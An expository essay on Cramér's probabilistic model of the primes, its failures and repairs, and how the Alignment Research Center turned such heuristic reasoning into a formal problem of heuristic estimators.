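# Cramér's random model of the primes and ARC's heuristic arguments program

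## What Cramér's random model says about the primes, and where it fails

Cramér's random model is a way of guessing facts about the prime numbers by treating them as if they were chosen by independent random draws. The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér published it in 1936, and number theorists still use it and later versions of it to form conjectures. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, used this style of reasoning as the pattern for a general theory of uncertain deduction, which they hope will explain and predict what neural networks do. This reasoning appeals to them because number theorists can often reach a good estimate by argument alone, long before anyone has a proof.

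### The model and the largest gaps

A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. By the prime number theorem, the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x, and the ratio of the two tends to 1 as x grows (log is the natural logarithm throughout). Near a large number n, about one number in log n is prime. That is about one in 14 near a million and one in 41 near 10^18.

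Gauss guessed this density from tables. Soundararajan recounts in *The distribution of prime numbers* that Gauss divided the numbers up to three million into blocks of 100 and counted how many blocks held no primes, how many held one, and so on. Those counts describe how primes bunch together and spread apart, which the prime number theorem does not determine.

There is of course nothing random about whether 1,000,003 is prime. To treat the primes as random means to build a random set with the same density, to prove what happens in that set with probability 1, and then to conjecture that the primes behave like a typical outcome. Cramér's set contains each integer n from 3 on with probability 1/log n, independently of all the others. (It starts at 3 because 1/log 2 is greater than 1 and so cannot be a probability.)

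The model also predicts how the lengths of gaps are distributed. For large n, the chance that none of the next h numbers lands in the set is a product of h factors, each close to 1 − 1/log n, which is about e^(−h/log n) as long as h is small compared with n. Gaps at least twice the average length should therefore make up e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, of all gaps, and gaps at least ten times the average about one in 22,000.

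To estimate the record gaps, set h = c log² n. The exponent becomes −c log n, so the chance of an empty stretch of that length after n is n^(−c). Summing over all n gives the expected number of such stretches. If c is above 1, the sum converges, and with probability 1 only finitely many occur. If c is below 1, the sum diverges even when restricted to non-overlapping stretches, which are independent, so infinitely many occur. The largest gaps near n should then be about log² n. Cramér proved that in his random set, with probability 1, the ratio of gap to log² n has limit superior 1, meaning that it comes close to 1 infinitely often and exceeds any fixed value above 1 only finitely often. For the real primes he said only that "some similar relation may hold".

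Tables of prime gaps support Cramér's prediction fairly well. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, report that, apart from a few of the very smallest primes, the largest ratio of gap to log² up to 10^18 is about 0.92. It comes from a gap of 1132 after the prime 1693182318746371, where log² is about 1230. Cadwell's proposed refinement, log x · (log x − log log x), has the same leading term and fits the data better, giving about 1105 at that prime.

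### The error in the prime count

The model also predicts how far the count of primes up to x strays from its expected value, the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. Random error in a count of independent draws grows roughly as the square root of the number of draws, and in Cramér's set the error stays, with probability 1, below x^(1/2 + ε) for any fixed ε above 0 once x is large enough. For the real primes, the same statement is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about where a particular complex function, the zeta function, equals zero.

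On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

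This is a success for the model, but only modest evidence for it. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis on other grounds long before 1936, and any model built from independent draws of the right density gives an error of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. The proof matters more because it makes an older bound unconditional. Cramér had shown that if the Riemann hypothesis holds, no gap between primes up to x is longer than a constant times √x log x.

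It replaces Baker, Harman and Pintz's bound of x^0.525, which *Weakening the Legendre Conjecture* still listed as the record in February 2026. The improvement is smaller than it looks because, ignoring constants, √x log x drops below x^0.525 only when x exceeds about 10^93. But the older bound holds only above a threshold that nobody has calculated and that is probably enormous, whereas explicit thresholds for results of this type are fairly easy to get if we assume the Riemann hypothesis.

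Either way, mathematicians can prove much less than the model predicts. At x = 10^18, √x log x is about 4 × 10^10 and log² x is about 1718, so the theorem allows gaps more than twenty million times as long as the predicted record. It is also too weak to prove Legendre's conjecture that a prime lies between any two consecutive squares, because consecutive squares near x are only about 2√x apart.

Proofs that long gaps exist fall short from the other side. The standard method picks one remainder for each prime p up to some limit, so that every number in a stretch from 1 to y has the chosen remainder for at least one p. The Chinese remainder theorem, which allows one to prescribe remainders for different primes at the same time, then locates a run of y consecutive numbers that are each divisible by one of those primes. In 2026 two OpenAI models improved on the best results of this kind. The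 stronger of the new bounds, in OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes*, is a proof by GPT-6 Astra that the largest gap up to x is at least a constant times

log x · (log log x)² · log₄ x / (log₃ x)²,

where log₃ and log₄ stand for the logarithm applied three and four times. The average gap is already log x, so the proof gains only a slowly growing factor over the average, where the model predicts a further factor of log x. Freiberg (2026), in *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve*, surveys the whole sequence of bounds since 1830 and puts even the newest far below log² x. For the largest gaps, then, the model's support comes from tables and from other conjectures.

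### Divisibility by small primes

Some of the model's predictions are plainly false. About half the members of Cramér's set are even. With probability 1 the set contains infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers, while the only such pair among the primes is 2 and 3. (How close together primes keep occurring is a hard question. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that Romyar Sharifi obtained from GPT-6 Astra, lowers the proved bound on the gap between infinitely many pairs of primes to 182.) The random set should also contain about x/log³ x triples n, n+1, n+2 up to x, or about fourteen trillion at x = 10^18. The primes contain none, since every such triple includes an even number, and any triple that includes 2 also includes 1 or 4.

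The error comes from assuming independence, and one can correct it prime by prime. For the pattern n, n+2, n+6, the model in effect gives each number an independent chance of 1/2 of being odd, so the chance that all three are odd is 1/8. But the three are always odd or even together, so the true chance is 1/2, and the estimate has to go up by a factor of 4. For a general prime p and a pattern of k numbers, independence would make the chance that p divides none of them (1 − 1/p)^k. The true chance is 1 − ν/p, where ν is the number of different remainders the pattern's members leave on division by p. The correction for p is the true chance divided by the independent one. For n, n+1, n+2 and p = 2, the correction is zero because at least one of the three numbers is always even.

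The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is that for any fixed pattern of k shifts, the number of n up to x for which all k shifted numbers are prime is asymptotically S · x/(log x)^k, where S is the product of these corrections over all primes p. Twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13, are the simplest case. The formula remains unproved, but Hardy and Littlewood reached it by a quite different route, which is some reason to trust it.

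The model predicts gaps well even though it is wrong about nearly every individual pattern. Soundararajan presents an explanation due to Patrick Gallagher. How many primes a short interval contains depends on all the patterns that fit into the interval taken together. Some patterns have S above 1 and others below, and Gallagher proved that the average of S over all patterns of a given size in an interval tends to 1 as the interval grows. So if the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is true in a suitably uniform form, the model's large errors on individual patterns cancel, and the typical gaps between primes follow Cramér's exponential law.

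The cancellation is imperfect, and the remainder becomes noticeable on longer intervals. If we weight each prime p by log p, an interval of length h near N has expected total h. Cramér's model gives this total a variance of about h log N. Soundararajan instead derives about h log(N/h) from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, and a separate calculation from the zeros of the zeta function gives the same answer. When h is the fourth root of N, this variance is three quarters of Cramér's figure, so the primes are spread more evenly than independent draws would be.

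### Maier's theorem and Granville's repair

For half a century most number theorists thought that the model had few flaws beyond these, and that it at least predicted roughly how many primes an interval contains. *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* (Pintz, 2007) describes the surprise when Helmut Maier showed otherwise in 1985. For any fixed λ above 2, the model predicts about (log x)^(λ−1) primes between x and x + (log x)^λ. In Cramér's random set, the ratio of the actual count to this number tends to 1 with probability 1. Maier proved that the ratio does not tend to 1 for the primes. For each λ there is a fixed percentage such that, however large x gets, some intervals fall short of the predicted count by more than that percentage and others exceed it by more than that percentage.

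Small primes are again the cause. Let P be the product of all primes up to some z. Whether a number shares a factor with P depends only on its remainder on division by P, so the numbers with no prime factor up to z form the same pattern after every multiple of P as after 0. In 1937 Buchstab proved a theorem that gives the density of these numbers among the first z^λ integers. The ratio of that density to their long-run density oscillates above and below 1 as λ changes. Primes larger than z can only occur among these numbers, and on average they are spread evenly over them. An interval that begins at a multiple of P therefore has too many or too few candidates for primes, depending on its length. Such intervals are very rare, which helps explain why nobody had noticed the effect in tables.

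Andrew Granville modified the model to account for divisibility by small primes. For numbers n between x and 2x, he discards every n divisible by a prime up to a limit A, slightly smaller than log x. He then includes each remaining number independently, with the probability raised so that the overall density is still 1/log n. The new random set satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, though with a weak error term, and reproduces Maier's irregularities. Pintz remarks that mathematicians could have made this correction soon after 1936 and could have used Buchstab's theorem to predict Maier's result decades before he proved it.

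The repair also changes the prediction for the largest gaps. Let Q be the product of the primes up to A. In a stretch of length y = log² x that starts at a multiple of Q, the candidates match the numbers up to y with no prime factor below about √y. These are essentially the primes up to y, by the sieve of Eratosthenes, so there are about y/log y = y/(2 log log x) of them. A stretch with a random starting point has about e^(−γ) · y/log log x candidates, where γ = 0.577… is Euler's constant. The special stretches have fewer candidates by a factor of 2e^(−γ), about 1.12, which makes them more likely to be empty. Because Q is much smaller than x, there are enough multiples of Q for an empty stretch to occur. In Granville's model the largest gaps are, with probability 1, at least about 1.12 log² x.

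So the better-founded model is further from the data, where the highest ratio is 0.92. This is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem, because the argument depends on log log x being large, and at 10^18 it is only 3.7. Freiberg thinks finite tables cannot decide between the constants. Such ratios can approach their limit slowly. Cadwell's formula, for example, gives 0.91 at 10^18 and still only 0.98 at 10^100.

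### A conflict that independent draws cannot avoid

Granville's change does not fix another problem, which Pintz found in the total count of primes up to x, where the model had seemed most reliable. With each prime p again weighted by log p, the variance of the total in Cramér's set is about x log x, so a typical error is √(x log x). But Cramér had proved in 1920, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the square of the true error, averaged over all x up to Y, is at most a constant times Y, so a typical error is at most a constant times √x. The model therefore overstates the typical error by a factor that grows like √(log x), which is 6.4 at 10^18 if the constants are ignored. This discrepancy is much smaller than Maier's, but it affects the count at typical values of x, whereas Maier's theorem concerns a sparse set of short intervals.

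Cramér's 1920 theorem assumed the Riemann hypothesis, but the model conflicts with the primes whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis were false, the true error would repeatedly reach some power of x with exponent greater than 1/2, and the model would underestimate it. The proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 showed that the model instead overestimates the error, so in this respect the primes are more regular than the random set.

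Pintz then asked whether a better choice of candidates would help. He considered models that fix in advance a set of "possible primes" between x/2 and x, including all the actual primes, and then draw independently from that set with the right overall density. He proved that if the variance of the count is as small as the true errors require, the set can contain at most a constant times x/log² x numbers that are not prime, compared with about x/(2 log x) that are. Building such a model would require knowing nearly the whole list of primes beforehand. Any useful model that gets the error right must therefore make its draws depend on one another.

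Banks and colleagues proposed a model with dependence of this kind. The sieve of Eratosthenes removes the multiples of each prime up to √n, and the numbers near n that survive are prime. Their model instead picks a random remainder for each prime p and removes the numbers that leave that remainder when divided by p. To get the right density near n, it must use the primes up to about n^0.56. The remainders are the only random choices, and each affects infinitely many numbers. For a wide range of patterns, the surviving set obeys the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture with an error of roughly √x, far smaller than the error in Granville's model. They prove that the error in the total count is at most √x times log x raised to a power slightly above 3/2, but this bound is too weak to show whether the dependence removes Pintz's discrepancy.

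Their model gives a less definite prediction for the largest gaps than either of the earlier two. The prediction depends on an unsolved sieve question, which asks for the smallest number of integers that can remain in an interval of length y after removing one remainder class for each prime up to about √y. As far as is known, the largest gap in the random set is at least about 1.12 log² x and could be larger by a factor of order log log x / log log log x. If the sieve question has the answer most specialists expect, the largest gap is about 1.12 log² x, as in Granville's model.

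Banks and colleagues also proved, without using a random set, that any set of integers satisfying a strong form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, uniformly over large patterns, must have gaps of at least a constant times log² x / log log x. If the conjecture holds in a certain averaged sense for still larger patterns, the bound improves to a constant times log² x. Sufficiently precise counts of prime patterns would therefore imply the lower bound in Cramér's guess about the order of the largest prime gaps. The upper bound, that no gap is much longer than log² x, has no such derivation.

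## How ARC turned a heuristic about primes into a formal problem

Each repair to Cramér's model began when someone noticed a relation between events that the model treats as independent. Number theorists use judgment to make these repairs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether a program could follow a rule instead, taking in arguments that point out such relations and revising its estimate as better arguments arrive. Their opening example is the number of twin primes, which they treat as Terence Tao does in his blog post *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture* (2012).

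### Counting twin primes

A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/log N, and so is x + 2, but nobody knows how to calculate the chance that both are prime. The presumption of independence is a default for such cases. If we have estimates for the chances of A and B and know of no relation between them, we estimate the chance of both as P(A) · P(B), and we revise the estimate if we later find a relation. For twin primes this gives 1/log² N, or about N/log² N pairs up to N. Letting the density change with the size of the number is more accurate. For N = 10^6, this gives about 6,250 pairs, the integral of 1/log² t from 2 to 10^6.

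The true count is 8,169, so this estimate is almost a quarter too low. The prime-by-prime corrections behind the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture remove most of the error. The correction for 2 doubles the estimate, because x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. The correction for 3 reduces this factor from 2 to 1.5, because 3 divides neither number for only one of the three possible remainders of x, while independence would give a proportion of (2/3)² = 4/9. The correction for 5 lowers the factor to 1.41, and the one for 7 lowers it to 1.37. As more primes are included, the factor tends to about 1.32, the Hardy–Littlewood constant for this pattern. The corrected estimate is about 8,250, or 1 percent too high.

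Tao's post states the reasoning as two heuristics. The basic one is to treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation between them. The advanced one is to treat events that have an obvious correlation, and no others that we suspect, as independent after conditioning on the cause of that correlation. *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example. One number in six is divisible by 6 and one in four by 4, but the chance of both is 1/12 rather than the 1/24 that independence would give, because each requires the number to be even. Among even numbers the chances are 1/3 and 1/2, so the chance of both is 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/12. The correction for twin primes is similar. Both numbers are odd with probability 1/2, and each is then prime with probability 2/log N, so treating these events as independent gives 1/2 · (2/log N)²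 = 2/log² N.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. The uncorrected estimate for the number of twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about one, so finding none or several would not be very surprising. There are actually four, while the corrected estimate is about 1.6, which makes the probability of four or more about 7 percent. The second is that the estimate is defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn it.

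The pair x, x + 1 shows how much a missed relation can matter. If we treat different pairs as independent, the same multiplication gives infinitely many prime pairs of this type with probability 1, as Cramér's random set does. In fact, the only such pair is 2 and 3. The calculation included uncertainty from chance but none from a missed relation.

The same steps give a probability of 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many twin primes. Mathematicians trust this conjecture more because, after a century of searching, they have found no further relation between x and x + 2 that changes the long-run count. That is good evidence, but the heuristic probability does not include it.

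Christiano and colleagues sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them for more than 75 percent of the conjectures, and that about 30 percent follow from Cramér's model. They warn against taking the figures too seriously, because without a formal standard they could not rule out their own bias or check how often equally plausible arguments lead to false conclusions. The survey also can't measure how often the method is right, since most of these problems are still open.

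### Why random models were not enough

Cramér's model already makes part of this reasoning exact, since mathematicians can prove results about the random set. Christiano and colleagues were dissatisfied with it partly because each random model covers a narrow range of questions. Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam, for instance, needed a different random set to study Fermat's last theorem. ARC would rather derive such models from simpler principles than keep a long list of them.

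The paper sketches a derivation for the density of the primes. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it. If we treat divisibility by each prime p as an independent event with probability 1/p, the chance that x is prime is the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes below x. The density at x then depends on the density at smaller numbers, and solving the resulting equation gives about 1/log x. The derivation is less secure than it looks, because the presumption of independence does not determine which primes to include in the product. For the actual primes below x, a theorem of Franz Mertens puts the product at about 0.56/log x. Checking the primes up to √x is enough to establish that x is prime, and the product over those primes is about 1.12/log x.

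ARC's next complaint is that people decide informally where a model applies. The history of Cramér's model supports this complaint. For half a century, most number theorists trusted the model's predictions about the number of primes in short intervals, until Maier proved those predictions wrong.

There is also no rule for making corrections. Christiano and colleagues point out that one obvious rule would permit arbitrary conclusions. Under that rule, an argument may prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property. The property "every member above 2 is odd" would supply the factor of 2 for twin primes, but other properties would support false claims. For example, let F be the statement that the members of the set from 3 to 100,000 are exactly the primes in that range. F is true of the primes and easy to prove, but Cramér's random set satisfies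 it with probability below e^(−30,000). Let T be the false claim that there are no twin primes between one million and two million, which the random set satisfies with probability of about e^(−5,000). Since F is true, "F or T" is a proven property of the primes. But T is so much likelier than F that almost every random set with this property satisfies T. Conditioning on the property therefore makes the false claim all but certain. The same method works for any claim with some chance of holding in the random set. Forbidding artificial properties like "F or T" would require someone to judge which properties are artificial.

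Finally, many convincing arguments use no random model of this type. SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If the output bits are fair and independent, and different inputs behave independently, the probability that some 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2^(−256))^(2^256), or about 63 percent. In another of the paper's examples, 15 balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, move in random directions, and bounce around the whole table. Their exact positions and velocities take 60 numbers to describe. Treating the balls as independent reduces this to four numbers for a typical ball, and leads to a probability of almost exactly 50 percent that most of the balls are on the left after 20 seconds.

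### Heuristic estimators

ARC modeled its proposal on formal proof. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof, and reports whether the proof establishes the statement, refutes it or does neither. A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity X and a set Π of heuristic arguments, and always returns a best guess, G(X | Π). To estimate the probability of a statement, X is defined as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The estimator takes a set of arguments because one may raise the estimate and another lower it, whereas a single valid proof settles a question. Like a proof checker, it does not have to find the arguments itself.

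*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how a heuristic estimate should change as facts are proved. Let X be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digits are calculated, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate of X should be 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate should be 78, the exact value of X.

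The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Constants: G(c | Π) = c for any constant c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- Respect for proofs: for any proof that X ≥ 0, there is a corresponding argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.
- Independence of irrelevant arguments: adding an argument with no bearing on X leaves G(X | Π) unchanged. This is informal, since nobody has defined "no bearing".
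- Invariance: repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- Presumption of independence: G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π) if nothing in Π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related. This too is informal.

Even the formal properties rule out some natural estimators. One such estimator takes proofs of upper and lower bounds on X as its arguments and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The best proven bounds on each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are then 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2 for each, and the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products is 1, so their sum is provably 1 and the estimator returns 1 for it, which violates linearity. If the estimator instead treated A and B as independent, it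 would return 1/4 for each product, and the four estimates would add up to 1.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, which tracks correlations through a calculation, has all of them except respect for proofs. This is a serious failure because the estimator can give a negative estimate for the average of a squared quantity. Raising such estimates to zero discards the information behind them, and the simplest way of doing so breaks linearity.

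The six properties might also be too weak, so ARC added a more direct test. It starts with an informal argument that some quantity X is about μ, such as the twin prime argument for numbers below 2^256. The argument should have a formal version π such that G(X | Π) is close to μ for every set of arguments Π that contains π, even if the others were chosen to mislead. The open problem is to find an estimator G that passes this test for as many good arguments as possible. Since anyone could write the expected answers into the estimator, ARC planned to keep a private collection of test cases.

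This test requires a way to tell spurious arguments from good ones, but nobody has defined the difference. Christiano and colleagues therefore choose cases in which a large revision would astonish experts, and presume that any argument for such a revision is spurious. This seems reasonable for SHA-256, because changing the estimate by even 2^(−128) would be a major event in cryptography. But it makes expert confidence the standard, so a test case written in 1980 about primes in short intervals would have penalised an estimator for accepting Maier's correct argument.

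### Arguments that mislead

Unlike a proof, a valid heuristic argument can move an estimate further from the truth. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no reason to favour either sign, so that the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2 even though the argument and the update are both sound.

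In this example the error comes from bad luck, but someone who selects the arguments can cause it deliberately. An estimator might receive a proof for each of the 8,169 twin prime pairs below a million, and no other calculations. It should count those pairs and keep its usual expectation for the remaining numbers, which brings its estimate to more than 16,000, about twice the true count. For twin primes below 2^256 the trick is harmless, because no list anyone could write down would noticeably change the estimate.

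Some infinite sums are worse. Suppose that each term is plus or minus 1/n^(2/3), with signs that follow no pattern. The sum almost certainly converges, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone can therefore push the estimate as high as they like by supplying more positive terms, however many terms the estimator has already received. The problem remains even if two opponents take turns, one arguing for a high value and the other for a low one. If a third of the terms have a numerator of 2 and the rest have −1, each argument for a high value moves the estimate further than each argument for a low one, and the estimate drifts to infinity. Christiano and colleagues also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but an opponent can keep swinging its estimate between those bounds forever.

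ARC responded that a full answer would have to consider how the arguments were selected, which the definition of an estimator leaves out. ARC thought the problem was confined to badly behaved quantities like these sums, and wrote that it would call the whole project into question if it affected arbitrary quantities.

### What later work established

In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) proved that linearity and respect for proofs are compatible for one task, estimating how often a boolean circuit (a fixed network of operations such as AND and OR) outputs 1 on random inputs. His polynomial-time algorithm gathers all the linear inequalities that the supplied proofs establish, adds those that must hold between a circuit and its special cases, and uses linear programming to find estimates that satisfy them all.

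Many sets of estimates usually satisfy the inequalities, and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. Taking the centre of the permitted region would be less arbitrary, but then irrelevant information changes the estimates. If nothing is known about three circuits, each gets an estimate of 0.5. Adding a fourth circuit that outputs 1 when all three do, along with the inequalities that always hold between it and them, raises each of the three estimates to 0.56, although this gives no information about the three circuits.

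Neyman also proved that no polynomial-time estimator can combine linearity and respect for proofs with estimates that always lie between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. If P equaled PP, computers could quickly count the solutions of any logical formula, which complexity theorists consider even less plausible than P = NP. In his proof, a short list of easily proven facts about a circuit forces any estimator with all three properties to give the correct output for every input, and linearity then turns those outputs into an exact count of solutions. So an efficient estimator that is linear and respects proofs must sometimes return an impossible probability, such as −0.2, though a proof about the particular circuit can correct any one such estimate.

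Christiano, Hilton and colleagues looked for a further property to narrow the choice. They started from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If Π′ is part of Π, they ask that G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′). In the example with square roots, the estimate before any proofs is 90, so 90 should also be the best guess of the estimate after the proof about √101. A stronger condition requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between the error in one estimate and its other estimates from the same arguments.

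Both conditions are hard to use in designing an estimator because they concern its estimates of its own output. A program might also satisfy the simpler condition trivially, by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′).

The paper therefore tried an external standard, which requires an estimator's errors to average zero over a specified distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with given predictors. This caused problems on two simple tasks. The first was estimating the average product of correlated Gaussian variables, where finding the right linear combination of two natural estimates is at least as hard as counting the solutions of logical formulas. The second was estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and column. Linear regression combined three estimates of the permanent accurately, but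 could give a negative answer for a matrix with no negative entries. A more natural combination avoided negative answers but failed the standard. The choice of distribution was also arbitrary. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, but had no replacement that satisfied them.

In October 2024, nobody had an estimator with all six properties, and the paper still described finding a reasonable one as an important and difficult open problem. Nor had anyone solved the problem of selectively chosen arguments, which can mislead an estimator. One proposal was to penalize an argument for every computation it contains. A misleading argument could still change the estimate, but anyone searching for arguments would have a reason to prefer a short one that explains a quantity over a long list of chosen terms.

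## When a heuristic estimate fails, must there be a reason?

An estimator can only allow for a relation that someone has pointed out to it. ARC's plans therefore also depend on the belief that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is such a relation to point out. Number theory has a few failures that mathematicians understand well, and Christiano and colleagues work through one of them, Fermat's equation, in detail.

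### Fermat's equation

By Fermat's last theorem, a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. To estimate the chance of a solution without using the proof, we can fix a and consider only values of b up to a. The sum a^n + b^n lies between a^n and 2a^n. That range contains about a^n whole numbers, of which a have the form a^n + b^n and about (2^(1/n) − 1) · a are nth powers. If we treat the two properties as independent, the expected number of solutions for this a is about (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2).

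For n = 4 and above, the sum of these terms over all a is finite. The estimated chance of at least one solution is 2.8 percent for n = 4, 0.14 percent for n = 5 and 0.005 percent for all higher exponents together. For n = 3, the terms shrink only like 1/a, so the sum diverges and the estimated chance is 1.

The estimate for n = 4 changes as more facts are included. When a is 6, the only fourth power in the range is 7^4 = 2401, and 2401 − 6^4 = 1105 is not a fourth power. Ruling out this case lowers the estimate to 2.3 percent. Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another solution, so only solutions without a common factor count as separate chances, which lowers the estimate to 1.4 percent. Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range, and allowing for this raises the estimate to 1.7 percent. Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which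 makes matches more likely and raises it to 2.2 percent. None of these corrections changes the conclusion, and checking a modest number of cases lowers the chance of a solution for any n above 3 to about 0.01 percent.

For n = 3 the heuristic is wrong. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and there are none. That alone could be bad luck, since a prediction of three would give zero about 5 percent of the time. But suppose that a³ + b³ = c³, and write A for a³ and B for b³. Then the cubes of A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³ and −A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³ add up to the cube of 3abc(A² + AB + B²). One solution would therefore generate infinitely many larger ones, so the independence assumption fails.

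This identity shows only that solutions would come in families, so the expected number could be large even if the chance of finding any were small. The converse, that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way, rules out solutions entirely, because there are no small ones. The estimate then drops from 1 to 0. But the converse is also most of a proof that no solutions exist. Fermat's equation is a case where a failed estimate had a reason, but we can't infer from it whether failures have reasons when no proof exists.

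Christiano and colleagues regard n = 3 as unusual. The same heuristic predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation too has none, but Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988. The smallest solution is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

### Chebyshev's bias

Another regularity went unexplained for much longer. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. Up to 100, thirteen primes leave remainder 3 and eleven leave remainder 1. If we count the primes up to x, remainder 3 is ahead for more than 99 percent of values of x, measured on a logarithmic scale. A simple heuristic would give the two remainders equal shares.

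The explanation is that the balance holds for primes and their powers taken together, with the square of a prime counting half as much as a prime. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so primes that leave remainder 3 must tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. (A footnote in the 2022 paper mistakenly reverses this bias.) The argument relies on a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis to functions other than the zeta function, so the Lean proof of November 2026, which covers only the zeta function, does not complete it.

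Christiano and colleagues predict that every such regularity has a heuristic explanation. They think mathematicians have already explained a significant majority of the well-studied ones, and that a thorough investigation would very probably explain any other within months or years. They doubt that they are just forgetting the failures, since an inexplicable pattern would be famous. But they don't list the cases, so readers can't count them, and by their own account nobody recognised the explanation of Chebyshev's bias until many decades after he discovered the bias.

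### Soundness

To state the prediction formally, ARC calls a statement heuristically implausible if arguments can push its estimated probability as close to zero as we like and no further arguments can bring it back up. An estimator is sound if no true statement is heuristically implausible.

This requires only that true statements keep a probability above zero, but that is a strong requirement for statements about all whole numbers. If each number has a 99.9 percent chance of having some property, and we treat the numbers as independent, the probability that all of them have it is zero. So if they all have it, a sound estimator needs an argument that raises the probability for each large number to very nearly 1.

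Some useless estimators are sound. One never assigns a probability of zero without a disproof. Another always follows the longest argument it has received, so a longer reply can overcome any objection. One could also build an estimator that gives even odds to any pattern that has held for the first 10^100 cases, or one that always leaves some probability for undiscovered reasons. Soundness is therefore interesting only for an estimator that works from definitions, as a proof does, and has other good properties such as linearity.

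Proving that such an estimator is sound is probably impossible. The proof would have to show that no statement about all numbers is true by coincidence, and Christiano and colleagues know of no technique for showing this of even one statement.

Some improbable statements are true for no reason. For example, some numbers have binary digits that no program can predict better than chance. Of the 2^k possible statements specifying the first k digits of such a number, one is true, and no argument can give it a probability much above 2^(−k). But that statement takes about k bits to write down, so Christiano and colleagues compare improbability with length. They expect a true statement of k bits to keep a probability of at least some small constant times 2^(−k). Only a true statement whose probability is well below this level calls for a reason.

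### The no-coincidence principle

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, came to a similar view by asking why mathematicians are so confident that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears as often as in a random sequence. Nobody can even prove that the digits of π don't eventually consist only of 0s and 1s. He answers that any bias would need a reason, and that nearly every reason he can imagine would produce a bias visible within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, and no bias has appeared. His general rule, which he calls the no-coincidence principle, is that whatever looks like an "outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason behind it.

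On this view, saying that π is probably normal means that there is probably no reason for it not to be. Gowers also describes a case where this kind of judgment goes wrong. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, and someone who had calculated twelve decimal places would reasonably conclude that it was a whole number. It isn't, and the reason it comes so close is that it is the sum of a series that begins with 640320³ and 744 and whose later terms are all tiny.

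Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements, since anyone can construct an artificial one that happens to be true. ARC would rather not depend on mathematical taste. Hilton, replying to a sceptic online, proposed using the length of the statement instead. For example, it takes 10 bits to specify one of about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of occurring, about ten will occur, and none of them needs a reason.

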